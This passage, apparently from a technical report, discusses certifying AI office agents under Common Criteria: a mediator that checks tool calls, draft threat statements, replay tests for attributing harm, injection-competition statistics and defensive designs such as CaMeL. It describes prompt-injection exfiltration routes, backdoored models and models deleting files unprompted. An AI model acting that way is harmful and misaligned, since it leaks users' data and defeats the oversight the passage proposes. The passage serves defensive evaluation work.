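A profile could go further and make the model part of the TSF, for example by requiring it to refuse instructions found in incoming mail. The laboratory would then have to test the model's behavior, which varies from run to run. Patel considers it unclear what a functional requirement for a machine-learning component should specify. Existing requirements usually give evaluators a list to work through, such as the encryption options a device offers, but a model's behavior does not reduce to such a list.

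This boundary is also harder to draw around a rented model. The runtime vendor would need the provider to supply documents and test access, and the evaluation could stall if the provider refused. One solution would be to evaluate the model separately and build the runtime's evaluation on the result, although a missed flaw could then spread as ROCA did.

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, has taken a more general approach. In 2025, it set up a working group with French evaluation laboratories and other organizations to develop methods for evaluating products that integrate an AI model. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes the results as generic approaches based on CC, with some extensions, that are not tied to a particular use or evaluation level. The group also plans to seek international approval. A generic method could work for a profile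 that places the model either inside or outside the evaluated boundary, and the public description does not make clear which ANSSI prefers.

All three talks were scheduled for October 1, 2026. The abstracts, written before the conference, appear to be the only public accounts of the proposals, as no slides or papers were available by early December. No protection profile for language models or AI agents appears to have been published or certified, apart from whatever CLR Labs has shared privately.

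ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* describes project 26160, which will write AI-specific notes for the assurance requirements and the evaluators' work units. The project is also considering a new class of functional requirements for AI. It began in February 2026, according to the German standards body DIN's project page, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*. The responsible committee is also reconsidering the boundary more broadly. In a letter to the CC users' forum, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2025) reported on a preliminary project about the TOE concept for "emerging and existing technologies". Until these projects finish, profile authors have to write any requirements for a model's behavior without an agreed catalog.

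### The model's behavior as an assumption

A vendor could avoid the problem by placing the model in the environment and adding the assumption that the language model follows the instructions of the developer and the user, and no others. Because evaluators do not test assumptions, the vendor would supply evidence only for the runtime's conventional functions, such as login, encryption and logging. The certificate would then mean that these functions work as long as the assumption about the model holds.

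Evaluations already rely on assumptions about behavior. They typically assume that administrators follow the policies in the ST at all times, as CCMB (2025) notes in its corrections to the standard. Without such an assumption, hardly any product could pass, because an administrator can usually switch its protections off.

The comparison with a model fails because an organization can choose, train and supervise its administrators and remove their access, while the company that uses the office agent has no comparable way to make the assumption about the model true. The assumption also conflicts with the known fact that models sometimes follow instructions in the material they read. If the supplier's hidden lines worked, the model would have violated the assumption, and the certificate would not cover the theft of the salary file.

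A profile could reasonably assume that the model provider keeps its service available or delivers the model version it advertises, because customers can put such conditions in a contract and sometimes check them. But an assumption about how the model responds to hostile text removes the main threat from the evaluation.

The table below applies the three boundaries to one example of each source of harm.

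| Event | Model untrusted, mediator evaluated | Model and data protected as assets | Model's behavior assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden lines in the supplier's message cause the agent to send out the salary file | Covered if a rule forbids the transfer | Covered only if the penetration tests include hostile mail | Out of scope |
| An employee tells the agent to delete the wrong folder | Covered only if a rule requires confirmation or blocks the deletion | Out of scope, because nobody attacked an asset | Covered only if the runtime has an evaluated confirmation or undo function |
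| The model deletes files that nobody asked it to delete | Covered if a rule forbids the deletion | Out of scope if the model itself is intact | Out of scope |

Only the first boundary can cover something in every row, because the mediator applies its rules to a tool call regardless of why the model made it. However, it will let through any harmful action those rules permit. The best choice for a first profile is therefore to treat the model as untrusted and place the mediator in the TSF. The profile can still protect the weights, instructions and memory as assets wherever the vendor controls them.

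### Boundaries that move or empty out

Patel finds that vendors sometimes draw the evaluated boundary so wide that they must provide evidence for components they do not control, or so narrow that it excludes what customers rely on. He blames marketing departments that want to certify as much as possible and consultants who look for the smallest claim that will pass. If the mistake is found late, the vendor has to redo the documents and test plans that depend on the boundary.

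Two published security targets contain traces of such changes. Patel cites a 2015 Canadian one whose revision history includes the entry "Expanded the TOE boundary to address certifier ORs". ORs are observation reports, in which reviewers raise problems that the vendor must resolve. The certifier evidently thought the original boundary was too narrow and had it widened.

The other is for JBoss, a Red Hat product that runs business applications. *JBoss Enterprise Application Platform 4.3.0 GA CP03 Security Target* (Müller and Masino, 2009) lists 18 versions of the document in under 15 months. Version 0.3 dropped most of the requirements on security management. Version 1.0 incorporated comments from the evaluators, added the "containers" to the target and updated the security problem definition. Four months later, a BSI decision about reliable time stamps led to another objective for the environment.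 It was sensible to leave this to the environment, since JBoss probably took the time from the operating system beneath it.

Patel presents the JBoss case as a boundary that moved in both directions during the evaluation, but the history only partly supports this. The management requirements were removed ten days after the first draft, before any recorded comments from evaluators, so the removal may have been ordinary drafting. Two documents are also too few to show how often boundaries move, though they are enough to show that evaluators and schemes sometimes correct one, which gives buyers some protection against a boundary that is too narrow.

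A series of reasonable delegations is harder to notice. The office agent's vendor might leave logins to the company directory, hostile mail to the mail filter, recipient limits to the mail server, confirmation prompts to the company's chat program, and detection of planted instructions to the model provider. Each of these systems may do its job well, but the evaluated runtime would do little more than pass text between them.

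An agent profile can prevent this by listing what a vendor may not delegate. The list should include the decision to allow or refuse a tool call, the rules behind that decision, the credentials (passwords and access keys) that the tools use, and the log of decisions. It should also include the display of any confirmation prompt, because an employee can't meaningfully approve an action if the prompt shows something different from what the runtime will do. For everything else inside the boundary, Patel advises naming in advance who will provide the design evidence and the test access. A vendor can normally provide both for its own mediator, but often not for a model it rents.

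### What the mediator has to do

In the office agent, the mediator sits between the model's output and the tools. It first puts the inputs of each tool call into a standard form, for example by replacing a shortcut with the file it points to or a mailing list with its members' addresses. It then compares the result with its rules and allows the call, refuses it or asks the employee. The runtime must execute exactly the call that the mediator checked. Otherwise someone could add an outside address to the mailing list after the check but before the message is sent.

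The rules might let the agent read the project folder and write to colleagues, require confirmation before a message leaves the company, and block access to the personnel folder. The facts used to apply these rules have to come from outside the model. The employee's identity should come from the login, and approval from a button the employee pressed. If the model's output could count as approval, an injected instruction could make the model produce it.

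Every tool call has to pass through the mediator, including calls from scheduled tasks, calls that save notes to memory and calls to tools that arrive with add-ons. The simplest safeguard is to give only the mediator the credentials for the mail server and the files, so that a call that avoids the mediator fails. If a general-purpose tool lets the agent run any command on the computer, a single permitted call can do almost anything, so the mediator also has to restrict what the command can reach. FDP_ACC.2 ("complete access control") in the CC catalog is suitable here because it requires the rules to cover every operation between the subjects and objects that the TSF controls. The profile must also prescribe a minimum set of rules, because otherwise a vendor could choose rules that allow everything and still meet the requirement to enforce them.

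The model must also be unable to change the mediator or its rules. Current agents often don't meet this requirement. Pirch and colleagues studied four open-source agents that run on users' own machines and accept third-party extensions: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. IronClaw's developers made security a main goal, and NemoClaw runs an existing agent inside a protective wrapper, but in all four, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes input. An attacker who takes over the input processing may therefore also be able to disable the control. Agents of this type can also install new skills or modify their own code. These findings may not apply to hosted agents, whose operators control the environment more tightly.

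Written safety instructions do not count as a mediator. Pirch and colleagues found that such agents keep security guidance in text files that become part of the model's context, where later text can override it. A second language model that reviews the first's tool calls may add a useful defense, but it also lacks fixed rules and can be vulnerable to the same hidden instructions.

Finally, the mediator must be small enough for evaluators to examine. A whole runtime is usually too large. OpenClaw, for example, had more than 100 publicly cataloged vulnerabilities in roughly its first half year, five of them critical. A separate mediator needs only code to interpret tool calls, apply rules, hold credentials and keep a log. The code that interprets tool calls deserves the most attention, because it handles text that an attacker may have influenced, and poor input checking is among the most common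 flaws in certified products.

Nielson's choice of EAL2 is a problem here because evaluators don't have to examine source code below EAL4. At EAL2, they would test the mediator and study its design but might not read its code, which wastes much of the benefit of keeping it small. A profile could add the source code requirement (ADV_IMP.1) to EAL2, but that requirement depends on more detailed design documents, which would raise the cost. Other countries would also not have to recognize the extra assurance unless the profile became a collaborative one. For a component this small, the extra work is probably worth the money even if only the home country recognizes it.

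### What the mediator cannot see

The mediator checks who is acting, which tool they are using and what it will affect. It generally cannot determine whether the content is true or harmful. If the model puts the wrong delivery date in the project plan, the mediator allows the edit because the model is permitted to edit that file. It also allows a misleading note to the team, because the model is permitted to message colleagues.

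Confidential information can also leave through a permitted channel. Suppose the hidden lines contain an instruction to include the salary figures in a reply to the supplier, and the rules allow replies to people who have written to the company. A ban on attachments would not help if the model typed the figures into the message. A filter could search for the exact numbers, but the model could round them or write them out in words. Blocking the salary file during this task would prevent this leak, but it would not suit a payroll employee who needs the file every day.

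Some leaks involve no tool call. The model's answer to the employee might contain a web image whose address includes the stolen figures. When the employee's software loads the image, it sends that address to the attacker's server. The profile therefore also has to treat displaying an answer as an action, either by passing answers through the mediator or by blocking automatic downloads.

Combinations of permitted actions are also a problem. An agent may be allowed to read a salary file and to send a message, but perhaps should not do both in the same task. To enforce this, the mediator has to record what the model has read and restrict its later actions accordingly. Such a rule is still deterministic and can stop a leak without recognizing the leaked text. However, it also blocks the agent when a payroll employee asks it to read the salary file and then send an unrelated message. Each exception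 for such cases makes the mediator larger and gives evaluators more combinations to check.

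## Writing the three sources of harm as separate threats

A profile that lists outsiders, users and the model as separate threats requires the vendor to answer for each of them. If the profile listed only one threat, that the agent does something harmful, a vendor could answer it with a filter for planted instructions and argue that the filter reduces the threat sufficiently. The separation doesn't change how a mediator works, since it blocks a forbidden tool call whatever its cause.

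### Three threat statements

Each threat statement must name a threat agent, an asset and an adverse action. CCMB also allows authors to describe the threat agent by its expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. One of its examples is a paid hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment who copies confidential files from a company network.

The three sources of harm put much the same assets at risk: the data the agent's permissions let it reach, its power to act in a user's name, and the runtime's own rules, credentials and memory. The threat agents differ. The threat statements below are a draft, since no published profile appears to contain threats of this kind.

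> T.INJECTION: An outsider with no account on the runtime places instructions in content that the agent will read. The agent follows them and discloses, changes or destroys data, or acts in a user's name against the user's wishes.

> T.USER_ERROR: A user or administrator acting in good faith gives the agent a mistaken instruction, approval or setting. The agent acts on it and discloses, changes or destroys data that the person did not mean to affect, or sends a message they did not mean to send.

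> T.MISALIGNED: The model issues tool calls that neither planted instructions nor the user's instruction accounts for. The calls disclose, change or destroy data, act in a user's name, or weaken the runtime's controls.

The hidden lines in the supplier's message are a case of T.INJECTION. An attacker could also plant such text in the agent's memory or in the description of an add-on tool. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has told the US government that it studies attacks on persistent memory and the tool supply chain, as well as prompt injection.

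The profile can list T.USER_ERROR as a threat because the standard counts people who make honest mistakes as threat agents. The statement covers only people acting in good faith because a dishonest employee could misuse their access without an AI agent, and conventional access control and logging already address that threat. It includes administrators because one wrong setting, such as write access to every shared folder, can do more damage than one wrong request.

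T.MISALIGNED is harder to fit into the standard. Software can be a threat agent, but CCMB attributes weaknesses inside the evaluated product to causes such as poor design, accidental errors in development and deliberately added malicious code, and relies on the assurance requirements to find them. If the model were part of the TOE security functionality (TSF), its harmful behavior would be one of these weaknesses. The profile can name the model as a threat agent only because it treats the model as untrusted.

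If the model is rented, evaluators may lack the evidence to examine it. CCMB places such a third-party component in the operational environment and requires an objective there that the component "works as intended". Read broadly, that objective would bring back the assumption that the model behaves well. The profile can prevent this by stating that the runtime relies on the model only to return text in an agreed format. An evaluator might dispute such a narrow reading, so a working group should clear it with the schemes before publishing the profile.

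The profile also has to state how capable each threat agent is. CCMB gives the example of a document that is inconsistent because it lists a very capable threat agent but demands little or no vulnerability analysis. The basic attack potential that evaluators consider at EAL2 fits someone who sends an email with hidden instructions, but perhaps not a strong model. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises developers to expect that highly capable agents will frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities and wrong settings.

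Their advice mainly concerns agents in training and testing, and an office agent may never try anything similar. Still, a profile that names the model as a threat agent should not treat it as a weak one. CC:2022 allows multi-assurance evaluation, which applies different assurance requirements to different parts of the TSF. The profile could therefore require a deeper vulnerability analysis for the mediator and leave the rest of the runtime at EAL2.

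### NIST's division and the responses to it

The American government has divided the risks differently. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, asked developers, users and researchers how to secure AI agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) has three classes of risk:

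- attacks on the model through data, either during training or in use, which include prompt injection and data poisoning
- models in which someone has deliberately placed a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only under certain conditions
- uncompromised models that still threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of data, for example because they pursue misaligned objectives or satisfy the letter of a goal in an unintended way

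Four days later, CAISI announced the request with a slightly different division. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* lists adversarial data, insecure models, and harmful action without adversarial input. It gives data poisoning as an example of an insecure model, whereas the request classifies it as an attack.

Neither version has a class for user error. NIST limited the request to new risks that come from putting machine-learning models into agents, and user error is an older risk. NIST does ask about human approval and ways to undo unwanted actions, which both help with mistakes. A protection profile needs to be broader than such a request, because losing a folder harms the buyer whether or not the risk is new. Agents also make user error worse, since one badly worded sentence can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

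In May, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worries about security hold back adoption. Most commenters also thought that established security principles still apply but need adaptation. The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, separately reviewed more than 80 substantive comments in *Securing AI Agent Systems* and found a consensus that prompt injection through outside content is the leading threat.

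The commenters divided the threats differently. Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed five categories. America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* lists three: poisoning during training, hijacking during use, and misbehavior because developers lack methods to guarantee reliable behavior. This list, too, omits user error.

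One complaint in the comments supports treating the model as a separate threat. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft both said that existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm. Those definitions require someone to have acted without permission, and the agent had permission. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, and that compromise the operator's limits or oversight. This is close to T.MISALIGNED. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists updating the agency's general incident response guide as future work.

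### Where poisoned models belong

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with a model's training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. The office agent's model might, for example, have learned to copy certain files to an outside address. The attacker is an outsider, as in prompt injection, but the harmful tendency is in the model's weights, not in anything the agent reads at work.

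The official documents classify such cases differently because they serve different purposes. An investigator looking for the attacker will group poisoning with other attacks. NIST, NSA and CISA focus on who directed the action, so they count the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as "instructed", along with actions caused by prompt injection. The America First Policy Institute gives poisoning its own category, which makes sense for a policy brief because it is mostly up to model developers to fix the problem.

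For a profile, what matters is what the runtime can do about each source of harm. Planted text passes through the runtime, which can label it, limit what happens after the model reads it, and keep a copy. Poisoned training data never passes through the runtime, and a vendor that rents its model cannot inspect the data. The mediator cannot distinguish a poisoned model from any other model that makes harmful tool calls for no visible reason. T.MISALIGNED should therefore cover poisoned models, and the profile should state that the origin of the harmful tendency does not matter.

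Poisoned memory belongs under T.INJECTION because the planted text enters the context again each time the agent reads its notes. An intruder who replaces the weights on the vendor's own server is tampering with a stored asset, which a profile would list as a conventional threat for vendors that host their own models.

This choice will make incident counts hard to compare with certificates. A company that uses the October definitions would not record harm from a backdoored model as a control incident, although it would count as the model's behavior under the certificate. To prevent this, the profile should include a note that translates between the two schemes.

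### Unreliable agents

In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and three colleagues object that agents "need not be misaligned to pose a threat". Their example is an airline's agent that approves a refund in only three of five identical attempts. Nobody attacked this agent, and it has no hidden goal, but the airline no longer has a consistent refund policy.

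The example describes a real security weakness, because a refused customer can ask again. If each attempt is independent and has a 60 percent chance of success, about 94 percent of customers will get the refund within three attempts (1 − 0.4³ = 0.936). An office agent that usually declines to show one employee another's files would have the same weakness.

The Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. The same agent often produced different results under identical conditions, and rewording a request could change what it did. Higher accuracy did not reliably bring greater consistency. Larger models were sometimes less consistent, which the researchers attribute to their having more ways to approach a task. The tested models were released between early 2024 and late 2025, so the results do not establish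 how consistent the models of late 2026 are.

Princeton University researchers place their findings in CAISI's class of uncompromised models. They object to CAISI's emphasis on misaligned objectives, and the objection applies equally to the name T.MISALIGNED. The wording of the threat avoids the problem because it does not mention goals. If the office agent deletes a folder in one run out of fifty for no apparent reason, the threat covers the deletion.

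Listing unreliability and misaligned goals as two threats rather than one would require someone to determine the model's motive before classifying an incident, and evaluators have no dependable way to do that. The difference still matters for testing, so the single threat needs two kinds of test. A model that fails at random will not search for gaps in the mediator's rules, but evaluators may need many runs to see it fail. A model that pursues a goal might search for gaps, so evaluators should search for them too.

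### A replay test for finding the cause

The same tool call can have any of the three causes. If the office agent deletes the folder "Supplier contracts", the file server records only the deletion and the account used. The account may not even identify the agent. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, reports that some investment firms and insurers let agents log in with an employee's credentials, so their records show the employee as the one who acted.

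To find the cause, an investigator needs the runtime's own log, including the full context before each tool call, the model version and its settings. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a compromised model can invent a justification when asked why it made a call. The paper instead proposes a replay test, which runs the agent again with the instructions in outside content weakened and blocks any tool call the agent does not repeat.

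He and colleagues use the test to stop attacks as they happen. An investigator could extend it to all three sources of harm in four steps:

1. Restore the context as it stood just before the harmful call and run the model many times, to find out how often it makes the call.
2. Repeat the runs after removing anything in the untrusted content that could direct the agent. If the call disappears, attribute it to an injector.
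3. If the call persists, ask whether the user's instruction covered it. If so, attribute it to user error.
4. Attribute whatever remains to the model.

The neutralized version of the supplier's message should keep the delivery date. Otherwise the agent might look for the date elsewhere, and that alone could prevent the deletion. The investigator should also keep the earlier steps of the task fixed, as He and colleagues do, because a small difference at the start can change the rest of a rerun. Two calls should count as the same if they have the same effect, even when their wording differs slightly.

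The third step requires judgment about what the employee authorized. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), a study of how models process planted instructions, offers a useful rule. The trusted request and the channel through which a passage arrived determine whether it counts as an instruction or as data. An employee who asks for a summary of an email has not authorized the commands inside it.

Suppose the agent deletes the "Supplier contracts" folder on three days, and the company restores it each time. On Monday, an employee asks for the delivery date, and the supplier's message contains a hidden instruction to delete the folder. On Tuesday, an employee tells the agent to delete the folder because she wrongly believes a colleague has copied its contents. On Wednesday, an employee again asks only for the delivery date, no message contains hidden text, and the agent deletes the folder anyway.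 The replay counts in the table are invented.

| | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions in 20 replays of the original context | 17 | 20 | 6 |
| Deletions in 20 replays with neutralized outside content | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Did the employee's instruction cover the deletion? | No | Yes | No |
| Attribution | External injector | User error | Misaligned behavior |

Monday's drop from 17 to 0 is far too large to be chance. Wednesday's difference between 6 and 5 could easily be chance, so the outside content probably did not cause the deletion that day.

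Testing for rare behavior takes many more runs. Suppose the model deletes the folder in 5 percent of runs, and the outside content has no effect on this. Twenty neutralized replays would contain no deletion about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰), in which case the investigator might wrongly blame the supplier. It takes 59 replays to bring that probability below 5 percent.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use the model's probabilities instead of counts. They remove the user's request and each untrusted passage in turn and calculate the influence of each part X on the tool call:

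influence of X = log P(call | full context) − log P(call | context without X)

To use invented numbers again, suppose the probability of Monday's deletion falls from 0.85 to 0.01 without the supplier's message, but only to 0.80 without the employee's request. Using natural logarithms, the message has an influence of 4.4 and the request has an influence of 0.06. The simplest form of the test flags a call when an untrusted passage has more influence than the request. Kim and colleagues caution that a request's weak influence is not by itself a sign of attack, because an ordinary failure of ability can look the same. Wednesday's deletion might show this pattern, with little influence from the request or any message.

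To save time, Kim and colleagues calculate these probabilities with a smaller stand-in model. This is reasonable for a live filter, but an investigator should rerun the model that caused the harm. That may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn that model, which is a good reason to run the replays soon after an incident.

Published results support the injection step. He and colleagues tested their defense with four models on two benchmarks, and no fixed attack got through. When attackers knew how the defense worked and could adjust their text over many attempts, 6.6 percent of attacks succeeded against an agent using Gemini 2.5, so a careful attacker can sometimes make a planted instruction look like part of the user's task. These figures do not measure how well anyone can attribute the remaining cases to the user or the model.

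### Cases the replay test cannot settle

Many instructions are ambiguous. If an employee writes "tidy up the supplier folders" and the agent deletes the contracts, the vendor will probably call it user error, and the employee will blame the model. Replaying the task more times won't settle the dispute, which is about what the words authorized. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend instructions that clearly state a task's scope and limits, but people in a hurry do not write instructions that way.

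A profile could at least set a default rule that an instruction covers a deletion only if the user named both the action and the folder, or approved a confirmation prompt that showed both. Laboratories applying this rule would fault the model for some reasonable interpretations, but two of them would usually reach the same answer.

Delegation causes a related problem. He and colleagues exclude requests such as "Complete the to-do list in this file" when an attacker can edit the file. The user has told the agent to follow the file, so neutralizing the file's instructions would remove the task along with the attack. Both the outsider who edited the list and the user who trusted it contributed to any harm.

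He and colleagues include cases of partial delegation. In one of their examples, the agent must write to Alice if a web page is in English and to Bob otherwise. The page may legitimately determine which of the two the agent writes to, but if it makes the agent write to Carol, that is an injection.

Some incidents have more than one cause. A fourth deletion, for example, might occur in 17 of 20 replays with the supplier's message and in 6 of 20 without it. If the message never prevents a deletion, about 65 percent of the deletions that occur with it would not happen without it ((17 − 6) ÷ 17). This percentage is useful for deciding what to fix, but it doesn't show whether the message caused this particular deletion.

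Human error and model behavior can also combine. An administrator might give the office agent write access to the personnel folder by mistake, and the model might then change files there that nobody mentioned. NIST, NSA and CISA list an agent exploiting a person's configuration error as an example of a control incident, which emphasizes the agent's part. A vendor should record both causes, because correcting one would leave the other in place.

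A backdoored model can defeat the test. Suppose the model deletes files whenever an email contains a certain harmless-looking phrase. If the investigator rewrites the email to neutralize it, the phrase disappears and the model stops deleting files, so the test wrongly points to an injector. The investigator therefore has to read the removed text. If it contains nothing that could count as an instruction, the model is a more likely cause.

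A more basic objection is that susceptibility to injection is itself a fault of the model. Removing the message prevented Monday's deletion, but a better model would also have prevented it by ignoring the hidden instruction. The deletion needed both the message and the model's weakness, and CC has separate terms for them. Whoever wrote the hidden instruction is the threat agent, and the model's susceptibility is the vulnerability they exploited. The deletion therefore belongs under T.INJECTION, but anyone comparing the quality of models should also count it against the model.

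### What separate threats change in an evaluation

Most of these difficulties arise after an incident, when the cause is unknown. In a laboratory, evaluators choose the cause. They can test T.INJECTION by planting instructions in a message and giving the agent a harmless request. For T.USER_ERROR, they can use clean messages and a mistaken instruction. For T.MISALIGNED, they can use clean messages and clear, correct instructions, so any harmful call comes from the model. A vendor needs the replay test mainly when investigating a customer's report and deciding what to repair.

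Separate statements also keep an assumption that is reasonable for one threat from weakening the treatment of another. A profile may assume that users have had suitable training, an example CCMB gives of an acceptable assumption. T.USER_ERROR already presumes that users mean well, but the profile cannot assume that everyone who emails the company does. It can describe the outsider as someone who cannot log in or change the developer's instructions, but an administrator can do both. For T.MISALIGNED, it can assume nothing about how the model will behave.

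Each threat also requires different evidence. For planted instructions, the evaluators have to adapt their attacks to the product's defenses, as a real attacker would. For mistakes, they have to check what the employee sees before approving an action and whether the employee can reverse it. For the model's own behavior, they have to run the tests many times and also try directly to get forbidden calls past the mediator. A vendor whose agent ignored every planted instruction in the laboratory would still have to show what happens when an employee names the wrong folder.

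## Requirements against instructions planted by outsiders

The hidden lines in the supplier's message are a typical case of T.INJECTION, the draft threat in which an outsider plants instructions in content that the agent will read. A vendor can train the model to ignore such instructions, or build the runtime so that following them does little harm. A laboratory can test a rule in the runtime much as it tests a router's lockout. A model's resistance is harder to certify because it is measured as a success rate, which changes with the attacker, the task and the model version.

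### How often planted instructions succeed

Much of the best evidence comes from public competitions in which participants attack agents for prize money. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the security company Gray Swan held with several AI developers and the British and American AI institutes. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent worked on a harmless task, and participants could insert text in one place, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent performed a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer.

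The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 3.2 percent succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5 percent. Participants had an unusual advantage, since they could read the conversation and knew which tool call to aim for. But the rate per attempt understates what a persistent attacker can do. Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and for every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts.

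Attackers can also reuse attacks across models. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks, those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the other models. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition that drew about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. The average success rate was 27.1 percent for instructions planted in outside content and 5.7 percent for direct attacks. Only about 3.4 percent of all attempts succeeded, so these averages must cover only some of the attempts, and they are not comparable with the 2026 figures.

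Newer models resist planted instructions better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, the attack success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an external injection benchmark. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports no successful attacks in 140 multi-step browser tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, although that result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2 percent.

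Other tests give higher figures. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, attacks succeeded in 19.6 percent of runs on average, and they succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3 percent) than against the smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4 percent). *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) counted full success in 5.6 percent of 14,560 runs of a single agent. Including partial success raised this to 7.6 percent under one judging method and 12.6 percent under another, so some of the variation between studies probably comes from how they count success.

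The success of an attack also depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment all failed. On a graphical interface, the success rate against the same model reached 57.1 percent by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards. For Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 percent for one strong attack, 33.6 percent for ten attempts and 63 percent for 100. The single-attempt figure would be of little use to a company whose mailbox is open to anyone, because an attacker could keep trying.

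All these numbers go out of date quickly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has turned its competition into a series, with several rounds up to August 2026, and has added a bug bounty on production agents.

### Training, filters and written rules

Most of the defenses behind these figures depend on a model's judgment. Developers train the model to give outside text less authority, add warnings to its standing instructions, or run a separate filter for planted instructions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call such defenses probabilistic because they make an attack less likely to work without ruling it out. The paper cites a study in which attackers who adapted to the defense bypassed one combination of trained defenses every time, and 12 other defenses with similar ease.

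Filters can also make an agent worse at harmless tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested the PIGuard filter on an agent that used the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from under 10 percent to zero, but the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 89.5 to 54.4 percent. Attacks adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time.

Training agents on more attacks may not protect them either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that doing so left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over. Written rules can also fail. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, describe "security reasoning drift", in which a model misreads the security rules in its context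 or only partly follows them. They recommend checking each action outside the model, and in their prototype a check took less than 10 milliseconds.

Model-level defenses are still worth having because they reduce the number of attacks the mediator has to stop. But they are a poor basis for a functional requirement, since an evaluator who sees 100 attacks fail learns little about whether the next one will succeed.

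### Designs that limit what outside text can influence

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model. They argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Their six patterns achieve this to different degrees, each by limiting what the agent can do.

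The strictest pattern is the action-selector pattern, in which the model picks from a list of predefined actions and never sees the results. This is safe, but the office agent could not read the supplier's message. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text. The office agent would commit to searching the mail, opening the message, editing the project plan and writing to the team. The hidden lines could not add a call that opens the salary file, but they could still falsify the delivery date.

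Two other patterns split the work between models. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. In the dual-LLM pattern, a privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The code-then-execute pattern extends this by having the privileged model write its plan as a program. Context minimization removes the user's own prompt once it is no longer needed, which matters more for a public chatbot than for an office agent.

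CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines the dual-LLM pattern with a written program and labels on data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. For the office agent, the steps would be as follows:

1. The privileged model sees the employee's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the supplier's message and gives it to the quarantined model to extract the delivery date.
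3. The interpreter stores the date in a variable, with labels for where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model can refer to the variable but does not see its contents.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the inputs against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

If the quarantined model follows the hidden lines, the worst it can do is return a false value. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. A sandbox that limits only which services the agent can reach would be weaker. If it permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send out confidential data in a plausible message (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025).

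The labels need a rule for combining them, because a model often writes one text from several sources. Kolluri and colleagues treat the result as untrusted if any source was untrusted. Its permitted readers are only those that all the sources have in common:

readers(result) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2)

Suppose the employee and the supplier may read the supplier's message, and the employee and the payroll office may read the salary file. Then only the employee may read a text that draws on both. This rule can be stricter than necessary, since the text might not contain any salaries, but it is easy to compute.

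### Following the hidden lines through the requirements

T.INJECTION leads to three objectives for the runtime and one for its environment:

> O.LABEL: The runtime shall record the source and permitted readers of all data it imports and of all text that a model derives from that data.
>
> O.FLOW: The runtime shall keep untrusted data from choosing consequential actions, and shall keep data from reaching anyone who may not read it.
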